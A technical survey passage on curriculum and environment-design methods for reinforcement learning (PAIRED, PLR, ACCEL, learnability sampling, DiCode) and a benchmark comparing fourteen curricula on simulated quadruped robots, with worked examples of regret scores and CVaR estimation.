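Together the changes more than doubled PAIRED's mean success rate and brought it close to Robust PLR's. But the best combination depended on the task, so someone with a new task would have to try several. In car racing, having both students copy each other worked best, while on mazes with 0 to 60 blocks the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. Mediratta and colleagues also tried replacing the learned teacher with a random level editor, but on the mazes the random editor did worse than the entropy bonus.

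### Regret that training cannot remove

A teacher that measures regret accurately can still choose the wrong levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe T-shaped mazes in which the agent must turn left or right but can't see where the goal is. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 however long it trains. In their ordinary mazes, regret never exceeds 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

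Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. They tested it with a game in which the agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers. The reward is 1 or −1 in levels where the agent can see the answer, and 10 or −10 in levels where it can't. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. They gave Robust PLR the exact regret, and it trained its agent almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden. The agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever.

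Beukman and colleagues minimise regret in stages. The first stage finds an agent with the smallest possible maximum regret. The second keeps that agent's behaviour in every situation it could meet on the levels already chosen, and minimises the largest regret on the remaining levels. Further stages repeat this until no levels are left. They prove that each stage preserves the original limit on regret and never increases the largest regret on the remaining levels. With their algorithm, ReMiDi, the agent pulled the correct lever every time it could see the answer, and still guessed when it couldn't.

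ReMiDi requires information about which sequences of observations can occur on which levels. This is easy to calculate for levers and small mazes but may be impractical elsewhere. The proofs again assume that training reaches an equilibrium at each stage.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to cause stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that most methods only estimate regret, so they focus less on levels where regret can't be removed. PAIRED's estimate may do little to prevent stagnation in a T-maze, though, because an antagonist that guesses four times finds the goal at least once 94% of the time, which keeps the estimated regret high.

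### Regret and the base distribution

Regret does not depend on a level's base probability b(θ). Suppose a delivery robot meets winding corridors on one trip in 1,000 in one building and on one trip in two in another. If the corridors are the same, so is the regret, and PAIRED would build the same mazes for both buildings.

This can be an advantage in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one level in 1,000, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training for the highest average return may never correct such a small loss, but a teacher that maximises regret will choose levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

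They prove that if the agent can see the whole level, a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return within ε of the best possible, for any distribution of levels. In their experiments, current regret-based methods were less likely than domain randomisation to produce agents that ignored the cheese, but still produced some.

The benefit depends on getting regret close to zero on every level. When that isn't possible, ignoring how often each level occurs can lead to much higher average regret. Suppose one agent has a regret of 0.05 on every level, while another has none on 99.9% of levels and 0.2 on the rest. Minimax regret selects the first agent, although its average regret is 250 times higher.

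The success rate on PAIRED's training mazes also doesn't measure typical-case performance, because the teacher looks for mazes where the protagonist does badly. Importance weights could correct for this only if the tester knew each maze's base probability and the teacher's probability of building it. The teacher's probability is available in principle, because the teacher network assigns a probability to every placement, but it changes with each update and may be almost zero for many mazes once the teacher has settled on a few designs. The base probabilities are unknown, and a tester who knew them could simply run the finished agent on mazes drawn from the base distribution instead.

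## Prioritized level replay and ACCEL: selecting and editing hard levels

Prioritized level replay (PLR) selects training levels without the neural network that PAIRED trains to build hard mazes. It draws levels at random, estimates how much the agent could still learn from each, and replays the most promising ones. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, designed it for games that generate each level from a random seed. PLR can be used without knowing how the generator works, as long as a level can be recreated from its seed.

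### Sample, score, replay

Each training episode has four steps:

1. Decide at random whether to draw a new level or replay an old one.
2. For a replay, choose the level by its score and by how long ago the agent last played it.
3. Run the agent on the level and train it on the result.
4. Give the level a new score based on this run, and store it.

Later versions store only the few thousand levels with the highest scores. This store is called the *buffer*.

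The score uses the agent's *value function*, which predicts at each step how much reward is still to come. In the original version, a level's score is the average size of the prediction errors during the run. An agent that always fails or always solves a level learns to predict that outcome, so its errors there are small. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that large errors should therefore mark levels at the edge of the agent's ability, where the outcome still varies.

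A score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, so PLR also favours levels with old scores. The probability of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ × ageᵢ / Σⱼ ageⱼ,

where rank 1 is the highest score, age is the number of episodes since the level was last played, ρ is the weight on age, and β controls how strongly the top ranks dominate. Here is an invented buffer of four levels, with ρ = 0.3 and β = 1.

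| Rank by score | Age | Share by score | Share by age | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 140 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The level with the lowest score is the second most likely to be replayed, because its score is so old. A smaller β concentrates the score-based draws much more heavily on the top-ranked levels. At β = 0.3, the top-ranked level would get about 87% of these draws, even in a buffer of 4,000 levels.

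Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game and tested them on levels not used in training. PLR significantly improved test results in 10 of the 16 games compared with choosing training levels uniformly.

### Why less training data can help

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* introduced a robust variant whose main change is that the agent trains only on replayed levels. It still plays new random levels, but only so that they can be scored.

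The argument for this treats PLR as two teachers. One picks high-regret levels and supplies a share p of the training, and the other supplies the rest at random. A student that learns from both may settle on a compromise. Suppose following the right-hand wall solves every winding maze but wastes time in open rooms, while walking straight towards the goal is quick in open rooms but fails in some corridors. If random levels are mostly open rooms and make up half the training, the student may do better on average by walking straight, even though it then fails in some corridors.

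At a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is within

2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p)

of the best possible. With returns between 0 and 1 and p = 0.5, this margin is 1. Regret can't exceed 1 either, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If the student trains only on replays, the margin is zero. The proof assumes that the teacher knows the exact regret and, as with PAIRED, that training reaches an equilibrium.

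The best evidence that training on less data can help comes from a car-racing task, which tested agents on 20 replicas of Formula One tracks. The robust variant and ordinary PLR had the same number of runs, but the robust variant scored significantly higher despite training on only half of its runs. It also did better on mazes, but there both variants had the same amount of training, so the robust one used more runs in total.

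### Two substitutes for regret

The theorem is about regret, and the size of an agent's prediction errors is not regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* therefore replaced the original score with two others. The first is *positive value loss* (PVL):

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0), with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ).

Here T is the length of the run, r is the reward, V(s) is the predicted future reward from state s, and γ and λ are constants between 0 and 1 that reduce the influence of later steps. If both constants are 1, the inner sum is the reward the agent later earned minus the reward it had predicted. PVL is then the average amount by which the earned reward exceeded the prediction, with shortfalls counted as zero.

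The second substitute is *maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC):

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)),

where R_max is the highest return the agent has ever had on that level.

The table shows both applied to four invented mazes. Each run lasts three steps, any reward comes at the end, the constants are 1, and a perfect agent would earn 0.8.

| Maze | Success rate | Predictions | Return this time | Best return so far | PVL | MaxMC | True regret |
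|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-solved | 50% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Rarely solved | 10% | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0% | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mastered | 100% | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

On the half-solved maze, both scores happen to be close to the true regret. The never-solved maze has the highest regret, but neither score is positive there. The mastered maze scores higher than the never-solved one only because the agent underestimates its own return.

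Mead and colleagues point out that PVL discards the errors where the agent does worse than it expected, which are the errors that hard levels tend to produce. MaxMC does better once the agent has succeeded, but success is unlikely on the hardest levels. *TRACED* (2025) adds a second term to PVL, based on a model's error in predicting what will happen next in the level. The paper proves that the right weight on this term lowers the upper limit on the error in the regret estimate. This doesn't guarantee a smaller error in practice, and the right weight depends on constants that a designer will rarely know.

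### ACCEL: editing stored levels

PLR finds a hard level only when the random generator happens to produce one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which builds on the hard levels already found. After the agent trains on a replayed level, ACCEL copies the level and makes a few random changes to the copy. It then runs the agent on the copy without training and stores the copy if its PVL is high enough. In the mazes, ACCEL began with empty rooms and made five changes at a time, each of which added or removed a block or moved the goal.

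ACCEL's editing assumes that small edits change regret only a little, so the neighbours of a hard level are probably hard too. This sometimes fails. A single added block can seal off the goal, reducing regret from high to zero, but this does little harm because the sealed level gets a low score and is dropped. The failure is more harmful when a hard level has no moderately hard neighbours. For example, if an edit puts a locked door across the only route, the new maze gets a low score despite its high regret until the agent has learned to fetch the key.

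Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits made while the agent was learning. They saved four versions of the agent, after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 training updates, and ran each on generations 27, 45, 53 and 63. All four could solve generation 27, which had the highest PVL for the 5,000-update version. By generation 63, the maze had become so hard that only the 15,000- and 20,000-update versions earned a high return.

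In another example, a level in a small grid with lava started with a direct path to the goal. Later edits narrowed the path and finally filled it in, so the agent had to go around. Three mazes edited from the same ancestor looked alike from the starting position. In the first, the agent could reach the goal by going up or left. In the second, the goal was on the left, and in the third, a wall blocked the left path. An agent that had memorised one route would fail on some of them.

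In 2022, ACCEL's maze results were much better than those of earlier methods. On 12 test mazes, its solve rate was close to 100%, compared with below 80% for robust PLR. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. The ordinary means were 90% for ACCEL, 71% for robust PLR and 62% for random levels. On a much larger maze of 51 × 51 tiles, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and robust PLR's 25%. At 101 × 101 tiles, the rates fell to 8% and 4%. Parker-Holder and colleagues used three of the 12 test mazes to choose ACCEL's settings, which may slightly inflate its results, but they did not use the 51 × 51 maze for this.

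Editing seems to cause the improvement. In a shorter experiment, ACCEL solved 79% of the test mazes on average, but only 58% when an equal number of new random levels replaced the edits. A third version, which used a network trained to make edits that would raise PVL, solved 74%. The difference between 79% and 74% is within the noise, but it gives no reason to think that optimizing harder for PVL would help.

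### Rehearsing what the agent already knows

Rutherford and colleagues checked directly whether PVL and MaxMC pick useful levels. They built JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal without hitting walls. The robot senses with a laser scanner, so it sees only part of the map. Each level is an 11 × 11 metre map, with walls filling up to 60% of it.

They ran their best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels until they had 2,500 levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. They then reran the agent on each level and compared that level's average scores with its success rate p and its *learnability*, p(1 − p).

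MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it was so noisy that many levels the agent always solved still got high scores. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that both scores track learnability poorly because they depend on the agent's predictions of how well it will do, which are hard to make when the robot can't see most of the map.

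The correlations come from one agent and are modest evidence on their own. The buffer contents, averaged over training, are more convincing. The last two rows come from sampling for learnability, the method Rutherford and colleagues proposed instead.

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
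| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| All random levels drawn | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen for learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

The highest possible learnability is 0.25. Levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more learnable than random levels, so the agents spent most of their training on levels they had already mastered. The mean success rate is lower on random levels than on buffer levels, probably because some random levels are impossible. The old scores seem to filter out the impossible levels, but they don't separate hard levels from easy ones.

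### Sampling for learnability

The case for p(1 − p) is that p is the chance that the agent gets a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. For pass-or-fail tasks, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the returns, as Monette and colleagues note. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores zero.

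In JaxNav, sampling for learnability draws 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates and runs the agent on each for 2,000 steps to measure p. It keeps the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p), and the agent trains on those until the next draw. On standard mazes, random levels make up half of the training.

Each draw in JaxNav uses up to 10 million simulator steps, compared with about 6.6 million for the 50 updates between draws. This was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because JaxNav runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics processor. Training took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR. In a slow driving simulator such as CARLA, choosing the levels would take longer than training on them.

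Rutherford and colleagues compared the methods using their CVaR test, which reruns each agent on its worst few per cent of 10,000 random solvable levels. They preferred this to the usual hand-designed test mazes, which are arbitrary and don't directly test robustness. Each agent faces its own worst levels, so two agents may be judged on different mazes. Unlike the CVaR test, sampling for learnability doesn't rerun the levels it selects, so some will have looked half-solved only by chance.

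| Task | Result on each agent's worst levels | Result on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | Sampling for learnability clearly best | All methods about equal on the average over all 10,000 levels |
| Standard mazes | Sampling for learnability clearly best | Most methods about equal on hand-designed mazes |
| XLand-Minigrid, a large set of tasks with varying rules | Better than PLR and random levels | Also better on the standard evaluation set |

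Sampling for learnability also did best in a four-robot version of JaxNav, on both hand-designed and random maps. PLR and ACCEL did no better than training on random levels.

In the single-robot results, the choice of training levels clearly affected performance on the worst few per cent of test levels but hardly changed the average. The advantage also depends on which levels are in the test. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in the standard mazes, all the methods did about equally well, even on their worst levels.

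Two further experiments suggest that the scores are the weak part of the older methods. In the first, Rutherford and colleagues used the same procedure but scored levels by 1 − p instead of p(1 − p), using only levels they knew to be solvable. On those levels 1 − p is close to true regret, and it matched sampling for learnability in single-robot JaxNav. It did poorly when impossible levels were included, because they get the highest possible score. In the second, they replaced MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL, and both methods improved.

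The exact shape of the learnability formula matters less. Moving its peak from a 50% success rate to 60% worked slightly better in JaxNav, but moving it to 99% worked badly. Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0 and 100% did worse than the standard formula but still beat PLR and ACCEL.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* notes that learnability is zero on any level the agent currently never solves, even if the level is feasible. Sampling for learnability also did poorly in Mead and colleagues' experiments on mazes with a key and a locked door. PLR did very badly there with PVL or MaxMC, but with the score Mead and colleagues proposed, it was the best of the methods that select random levels. A teacher that builds the maze piece by piece as the agent explores it did better still, though training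 took about four times as long. The teacher's advantage grew on larger mazes, where random levels that require the key are even harder to find.

Learnability can also be high on levels where success depends on luck. In the T-shaped mazes of Beukman and colleagues, the agent can only guess, so learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25 however long the agent trains. Switching from regret to learnability therefore does not fix regret stagnation.

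### Levels written as programs

All these methods search a fixed list of parameters, such as the positions of blocks. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) instead had a language model write the levels as Python programs. Their system, DiCode, trains an agent to play Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and armour, and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. Each program sets a goal for the level and can change the map, the player's starting equipment, the strength of the enemies and some of the rules.

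DiCode creates a level in four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the stored levels, favouring those with high learnability. The agent must solve the parent at least half the time, and any earlier offspring of that parent less than a quarter of the time.
2. Give the language model a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and ask it to describe a new level.
3. Have the model turn the description into code.
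4. Run the code briefly and discard it if it crashes.

The agent then trains on a mixture of new levels, old levels selected for replay with PLR's formula (using learnability as the score), and the ordinary game. The ordinary game always makes up 20% of training, partly to stop the agent from drifting from the task it will eventually face.

Each level also gives a large bonus for reaching its goal. Without the bonus, the agent collected easy rewards such as food and ignored the goal. Its success rate was then low even on levels that weren't hard, so the rate was a misleading guide to what the language model should write next.

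In one stored level, the agent learned to make iron armour, starting with workstations and extra equipment. The language model then edited the level to remove that help and expand the goal, and a later descendant added more enemies. The agent's average success rate on its training levels stayed near 50% throughout.

Mitsides and colleagues tested the agents on 1,024 worlds from the ordinary game that they had not trained on.

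| | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 48.6 | 41.6 |
| Made iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reached the second dangerous floor | 32% | 9% |
| Defeated a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |

An agent trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum had a mean return of 41.6, and PLR and sampling for learnability did no better. Those two methods could choose only among random seeds, which change the terrain but not the equipment or the rules, so this is not a fair comparison of ways to choose levels. When Mitsides and colleagues let the language model choose only the goals, the mean return fell to 42.8, so most of the gain came from being able to change the world. Feedback also mattered, since the return was 41.1 when the model wrote levels without seeing the parent or the agent's results. Smaller language models produced worse curricula, with returns of 45.9 and 44.4.

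### Reading a buffer as a map of weaknesses

The buffer at the end of training can be a poor guide to the agent's weak points. In JaxNav, the agents solved half of the levels in the PLR buffers at least 96% of the time. The buffer can also leave out the worst weaknesses, because a level that the agent has never solved gets a low score from PVL, MaxMC and learnability.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report one case where the buffer was informative and one where it was not. In the mouse-and-cheese task, the levels that matter are the rare ones with the cheese away from the corner. PLR and ACCEL selected these levels far more often than the generator produced them. Agents trained with these methods learned to go to the cheese when such levels made up 1% of the generator's output, while agents trained on random levels needed about 10%.

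In another task, the mouse collects keys to open chests. The levels that matter have many keys and few chests, so a mouse that pursues keys for their own sake will waste time collecting ones it doesn't need. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret from the best return the agent had achieved on a level, much as MaxMC does. High returns on these levels rarely happen by chance, so the estimates were too low, and ACCEL did worse than training on random levels. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL performed well on this task.

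The number of times a weakness appears in the buffer is a poor measure of how common it is, because ACCEL can fill a buffer with descendants of a few levels. When Parker-Holder and colleagues tried a smaller buffer with no new random levels in the lava grid, the ten most successful ancestors accounted for a larger share of the hardest levels, and the agent did worse on test levels. Importance weights can't realistically correct the counts, because the probability of an edited level depends on every chain of edits that could have produced it.

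To use the buffer, a tester should run the finished agent on each stored level several times, discard the levels it now solves reliably, check that the rest are solvable, and group the near-copies. This gives a list of real failures, much like a falsifier's, but not a failure rate.

The random levels that the algorithm draws before selecting any are more useful than the selected ones for estimating the agent's success rate. Robust PLR and sampling for learnability both run the agent on these random levels without training on them, so its success rate there is a fair estimate of its average performance on the generator's levels. In JaxNav, the success rate averaged over training was 69% on the random levels and 59% on the levels chosen for learnability. The 69% would apply to a robot in a real building only if the generator produced each kind of floor plan about as often as the robot would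 meet it.

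## Fourteen training curricula compared on five quadruped robots

ACCEL starts from very easy levels, such as empty rooms, while PLR draws its new levels from the full random generator. When ACCEL does better, the reason could be the easy start rather than the way it selects and edits levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared these explanations by training simulated four-legged robots to walk over rough ground.

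They used five robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, which Wrocław University of Science and Technology built. On each robot, they trained five agents with each of fourteen *curricula*, or ways of choosing training levels, for a total of 350 training runs. All runs used the same learning algorithm. Every curriculum had the same number of training steps on a given robot, 300 million for W01-TEK and about a billion for the others.

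### Eight terrain parameters

A level is a patch of ground with eight free parameters.

| Feature | Parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Angle | 20° down to 18° up |
| Stairs | Height and width | Steps of 8 cm down to 5 cm up, 15 to 60 cm wide |
| Bumps | Height and spacing | Up to 10 cm high, 20 cm to 1 metre apart |
| Gaps | Width | Up to 6 cm |
| Blocks | Height and size | Up to 6 cm high, 15 to 60 cm across |

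The lengths scale with the size of the robot. The robot can't see the ground and has to follow a randomly chosen speed and turning command. It succeeds if it never falls and ends up at least a set distance from its starting point, about a metre for a robot of standard size.

Full-strength levels were too hard for most of the robots. With the best curriculum, Go1 solved 19% of these levels, and Go2, Barkour and Spot each solved no more than 5%. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore scale each level towards flat ground by a difficulty factor d. Their main test uses 2,048 random levels at d = 0.25, which turns a 16° slope into a 4° slope and a 6 cm gap into a 1.5 cm gap.

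A second test uses seven types of terrain that no curriculum trains on: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and blocks, each at four strengths. Each of these held-out levels has only one kind of obstacle, while nearly every random level combines all five features in the table.

### Easy levels without selection

Three of the fourteen curricula are forms of domain randomisation. The first draws levels at full difficulty. The second scales every level down to a tenth of full difficulty, which is also how ACCEL gets its new levels in this benchmark. The third gives each level a random difficulty between zero and full. If ACCEL beats the first curriculum but not the second, its selection and editing of levels probably didn't cause the improvement.

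PLR draws the same full-difficulty levels as plain randomisation but trains only on those it selects, so comparing the two shows what selection adds when training doesn't start with easy levels.

Gilewicz and colleagues also included a *terrain curriculum*, the usual method for training legged robots. It uses the same 256 random terrains throughout training and adjusts only their difficulty. Each terrain gets harder when at least half of its 32 simulated robots succeed, and easier when they cover less than half the commanded distance. This curriculum adapts to the student's performance but doesn't search for informative terrains.

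The remaining ten curricula are two versions of PLR, four of ACCEL and four of PAIRED. The table shows success rates for nine of the fourteen.

| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-difficulty randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy randomisation | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Mixed randomisation | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
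| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PLR, scored by PVL | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PLR, scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL, scored by PVL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL, scored by learning progress | 64.0% | 40.4% | 59.0% | 30.1% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

*Learning progress* is the change in the student's average return since it last trained on the level.

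On Go1's random levels, selection without an easy start raised the success rate by 11 points, from 34.9% to 45.9%. Easy levels without selection (easy randomisation) raised it by almost 27 points, to 61.6%. ACCEL with learning progress had the highest rate, 64.0%, but this was not significantly higher than easy randomisation. Both are close to the ceiling of about 70%. Even a robot that followed its commands perfectly would not always get far enough from the start to succeed, because of the turning commands.

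The main test favours the easy start, since quarter-difficulty levels are much more like tenth-difficulty levels than full-difficulty ones. However, full-difficulty randomisation also did badly on full-difficulty levels, the distribution it trains on. On Go1 it solved 3.9% of them, the lowest of the fourteen curricula, while easy randomisation solved 13.2% and the terrain curriculum 19.1%. A robot that falls over on almost every level probably has few successes to learn from. So training on the test distribution does not guarantee the best average on that test, at least within a fixed number of steps.

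Selection mattered more on held-out terrain, where easy randomisation was not among the best curricula on any robot. On Barkour, it solved 28.3% of the held-out terrain, less than either version of PLR, although it solved far more of the random levels than they did.

### Different leaders on different terrain

PLR scored by learnability shows the sharpest reversal. On Barkour, it solved only 31.1% of random levels but led on held-out terrain with 45.2%. This variant of PLR only approximates sampling for learnability, the method Rutherford and colleagues proposed, because it keeps PLR's buffer.

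Gaps probably explain much of the reversal. Gilewicz and colleagues also varied one feature at a time and recorded the largest size at which a robot succeeded half the time. After easy randomisation, Barkour could cross gaps of 1.5 cm, the widest in the quarter-difficulty levels. After PLR with learnability, it failed at even the narrowest gap tested, but it could climb 4.4 cm steps, compared with 3.5 cm after easy randomisation. Barkour could cross gaps of any tested size after only six of the fourteen curricula. It solved more than half of the random levels after each of those six, and no more than 37% after any of the other eight.

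Being able to cross a 1.5 cm gap is of little use on held-out terrain, because only one of the seven types has trenches, and the narrowest are 5 cm wide. Even the random levels may not test real gaps, because the simulator stores ground height only at points 5 cm apart. A 1.5 cm gap therefore probably appears as scattered pits instead of a continuous trench.

The leader also changed on two other robots:

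| Robot | Leader on random levels | Leader on held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL with larger edits, 91.2% | The same, 59.0% |
| Go1 | ACCEL with learning progress, 64.0% | Terrain curriculum, 45.8% |
| Go2 | Terrain curriculum, 34.1% | ACCEL, 33.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum, 60.1% | PLR with learnability, 45.2% |
| Spot | PAIRED with two-way cloning, 17.9% | The same, 23.2% |

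A change in the top-ranked curriculum can overstate how much the two tests disagree. On each of the three robots where the top-ranked curriculum changed, at least one curriculum was statistically tied with the best on both tests. For Go1 and Barkour, this was the terrain curriculum.

Gilewicz and colleagues count a curriculum as among the best if it has the highest mean or is not significantly below the curriculum that does. With five robots and four test sets (random levels at quarter, half and full difficulty, and held-out terrain), there are 20 groups of best curricula. No curriculum is in all 20. The terrain curriculum is in 13, ACCEL is in 11, and full-difficulty randomisation and PLR scored by PVL are in none.

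This way of counting can favour inconsistent methods. On W01-TEK's random levels, PAIRED with two-way cloning, in which both students copy each other, averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 26 points. It counts as one of the best because its results varied too much for the test to rule it out. Easy randomisation averaged 90.2% and varied by less than a point, but doesn't count as one of the best. On Go2, two-way cloning solved 0.2% of random levels, so its lead on Spot is a poor reason to choose it for a new robot.

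### Why the worst levels look worse than they are

Gilewicz and colleagues measured robustness as each agent's CVaR over its worst 25% of levels. They ran each agent on every level eight times, in two sets of four, to avoid *selection noise*, the error that comes from using the same runs to find the worst levels and to score them.

Suppose there are 2,000 levels and the agent's true success rate is 50% on each. The number of successes in four runs follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of exactly k successes is C(4, k)/16, where C(4, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of four.

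| Successes in four runs | Probability | Expected levels | Levels in the worst 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 500 | 375 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 750 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 125 | 0 |

The worst quarter consists of all 125 levels with no successes and 375 of those with one. Its apparent success rate is

(125 × 0 + 375 × 0.25) / 500 ≈ 0.19.

The true rate on these 500 levels is 0.5.

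Rutherford and colleagues rerun the worst levels, but Gilewicz and colleagues use the runs they already have. They rank the levels on the first set of four runs and score the worst quarter on the second set, then swap the two sets and average the results, which statisticians call *cross-fitting*. In a simulation of the example above, this gave 0.49. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) uses cross-fitting to estimate how well a treatment works for the people it helps least.

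Cross-fitting removes the bad luck from the score, but the ranking is still based on only four runs. When some levels really are harder, the ranking misses some of them and the score is too high. Suppose the true success rate is 20% on a quarter of the levels and 60% on the rest. About a third of the levels ranked in the worst quarter will be 60% levels, so the cross-fitted score will be about 0.34 instead of 0.2. Using the same runs to rank and score the levels would give about 0.13.

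A better ranking would combine results from similar levels. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, address a harder version of this problem, where each person in a dataset has only one recorded outcome. They use part of the data to train a second model that predicts the evaluated model's average error from attributes such as age and race. They then use the rest to estimate performance on the worst-off share of people, correcting for the second model's mistakes. For the robots, the attributes could be the eight terrain parameters, so that a fall on one steep staircase would also raise the predicted danger of other steep staircases.

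The cross-fitted scores show that four runs sometimes reveal almost nothing about which levels are hard. With full-difficulty randomisation, W01-TEK solved 84.5% of the random levels and 84.6% of the quarter ranked worst. Its failures at this difficulty probably depend more on luck and on the commands than on the terrain. If the same runs had been used for both ranking and scoring, the worst quarter would have scored about 62% even if all the levels were equally hard. Barkour's levels did differ in difficulty, since after easy randomisation it solved 59.5% on average but 48.4% in the worst quarter.

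On every robot except Spot, the curricula with the best scores on the worst quarter were also among the best on average. So on those four robots, the leading curricula did not get a high average at the expense of scoring poorly on the hardest levels.

### Comparing two curricula level by level

Two agents with the same average success rate can have quite different weaknesses. If one solves every level 60% of the time and the other always solves 60% of the levels but never the rest, both average 60%, yet their success rates on each level differ by an average of 48 points.

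To detect such differences, Gilewicz and colleagues compare two curricula level by level. They pool the eight runs of each of the five agents, which gives 40 runs per level for each curriculum, and count the levels on which the first curriculum has a higher, lower or equal success rate. They also average the difference in success rate across levels, which shows which curriculum is better overall, and the absolute difference, which shows how much the two differ on individual levels.

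Some of that second average comes from chance. If two identical agents each succeed half the time on a level, their success rates over 40 runs each will differ by about 9 points on average. Gilewicz and colleagues calculate how large the average difference would be if both curricula had the same true success rate on each level, and compare the measured difference with it.

This reference value accounts for chance variation in the test runs but not in training. Two groups of five agents trained with the same curriculum could learn different skills and differ by more than the reference value. Pooling also hides differences within a group. A level that two of the five agents always solve and the other three never solve looks the same as one that every agent solves 40% of the time.

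### What the rankings depend on

Gilewicz and colleagues trained all the agents with one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and tested them only in simulation. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training stopped, so the ranking of the curricula could change with longer training. Five agents per curriculum is a small sample, especially on Go2, where some agents never learned to walk. To find the best curricula, Gilewicz and colleagues made 260 comparisons with the leaders without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences counted as significant are probably due to chance.

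The curricula had the same limit on training steps but used different amounts of computing, because the limit didn't count the steps PAIRED uses to train its antagonist. On Go1, PAIRED simulated 2 billion steps while the others simulated 1 billion, and it took nearly twice as long, so a shortage of simulation can't explain its poor results there. The limit did count the runs that PLR and ACCEL use only to score levels, which put them at a disadvantage. On Go1, ACCEL's student learned from only 786 million of its 1 billion steps.

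Gilewicz and colleagues drew the random levels uniformly from ranges they chose to suit W01-TEK. No real site will have slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks in those proportions, so 64.0% does not estimate how often a Go1 would succeed in the field.

The score for the worst quarter depends less on the exact proportions. Li and colleagues show that it equals the lowest average over any group that makes up at least a quarter of the levels. If Barkour's true score is 48%, it will succeed at least 48% of the time in any mix of these levels where no level is more than four times as common as in the test. An office building with flat floors and a few staircases is well outside that limit, because almost none of the random levels look like it.

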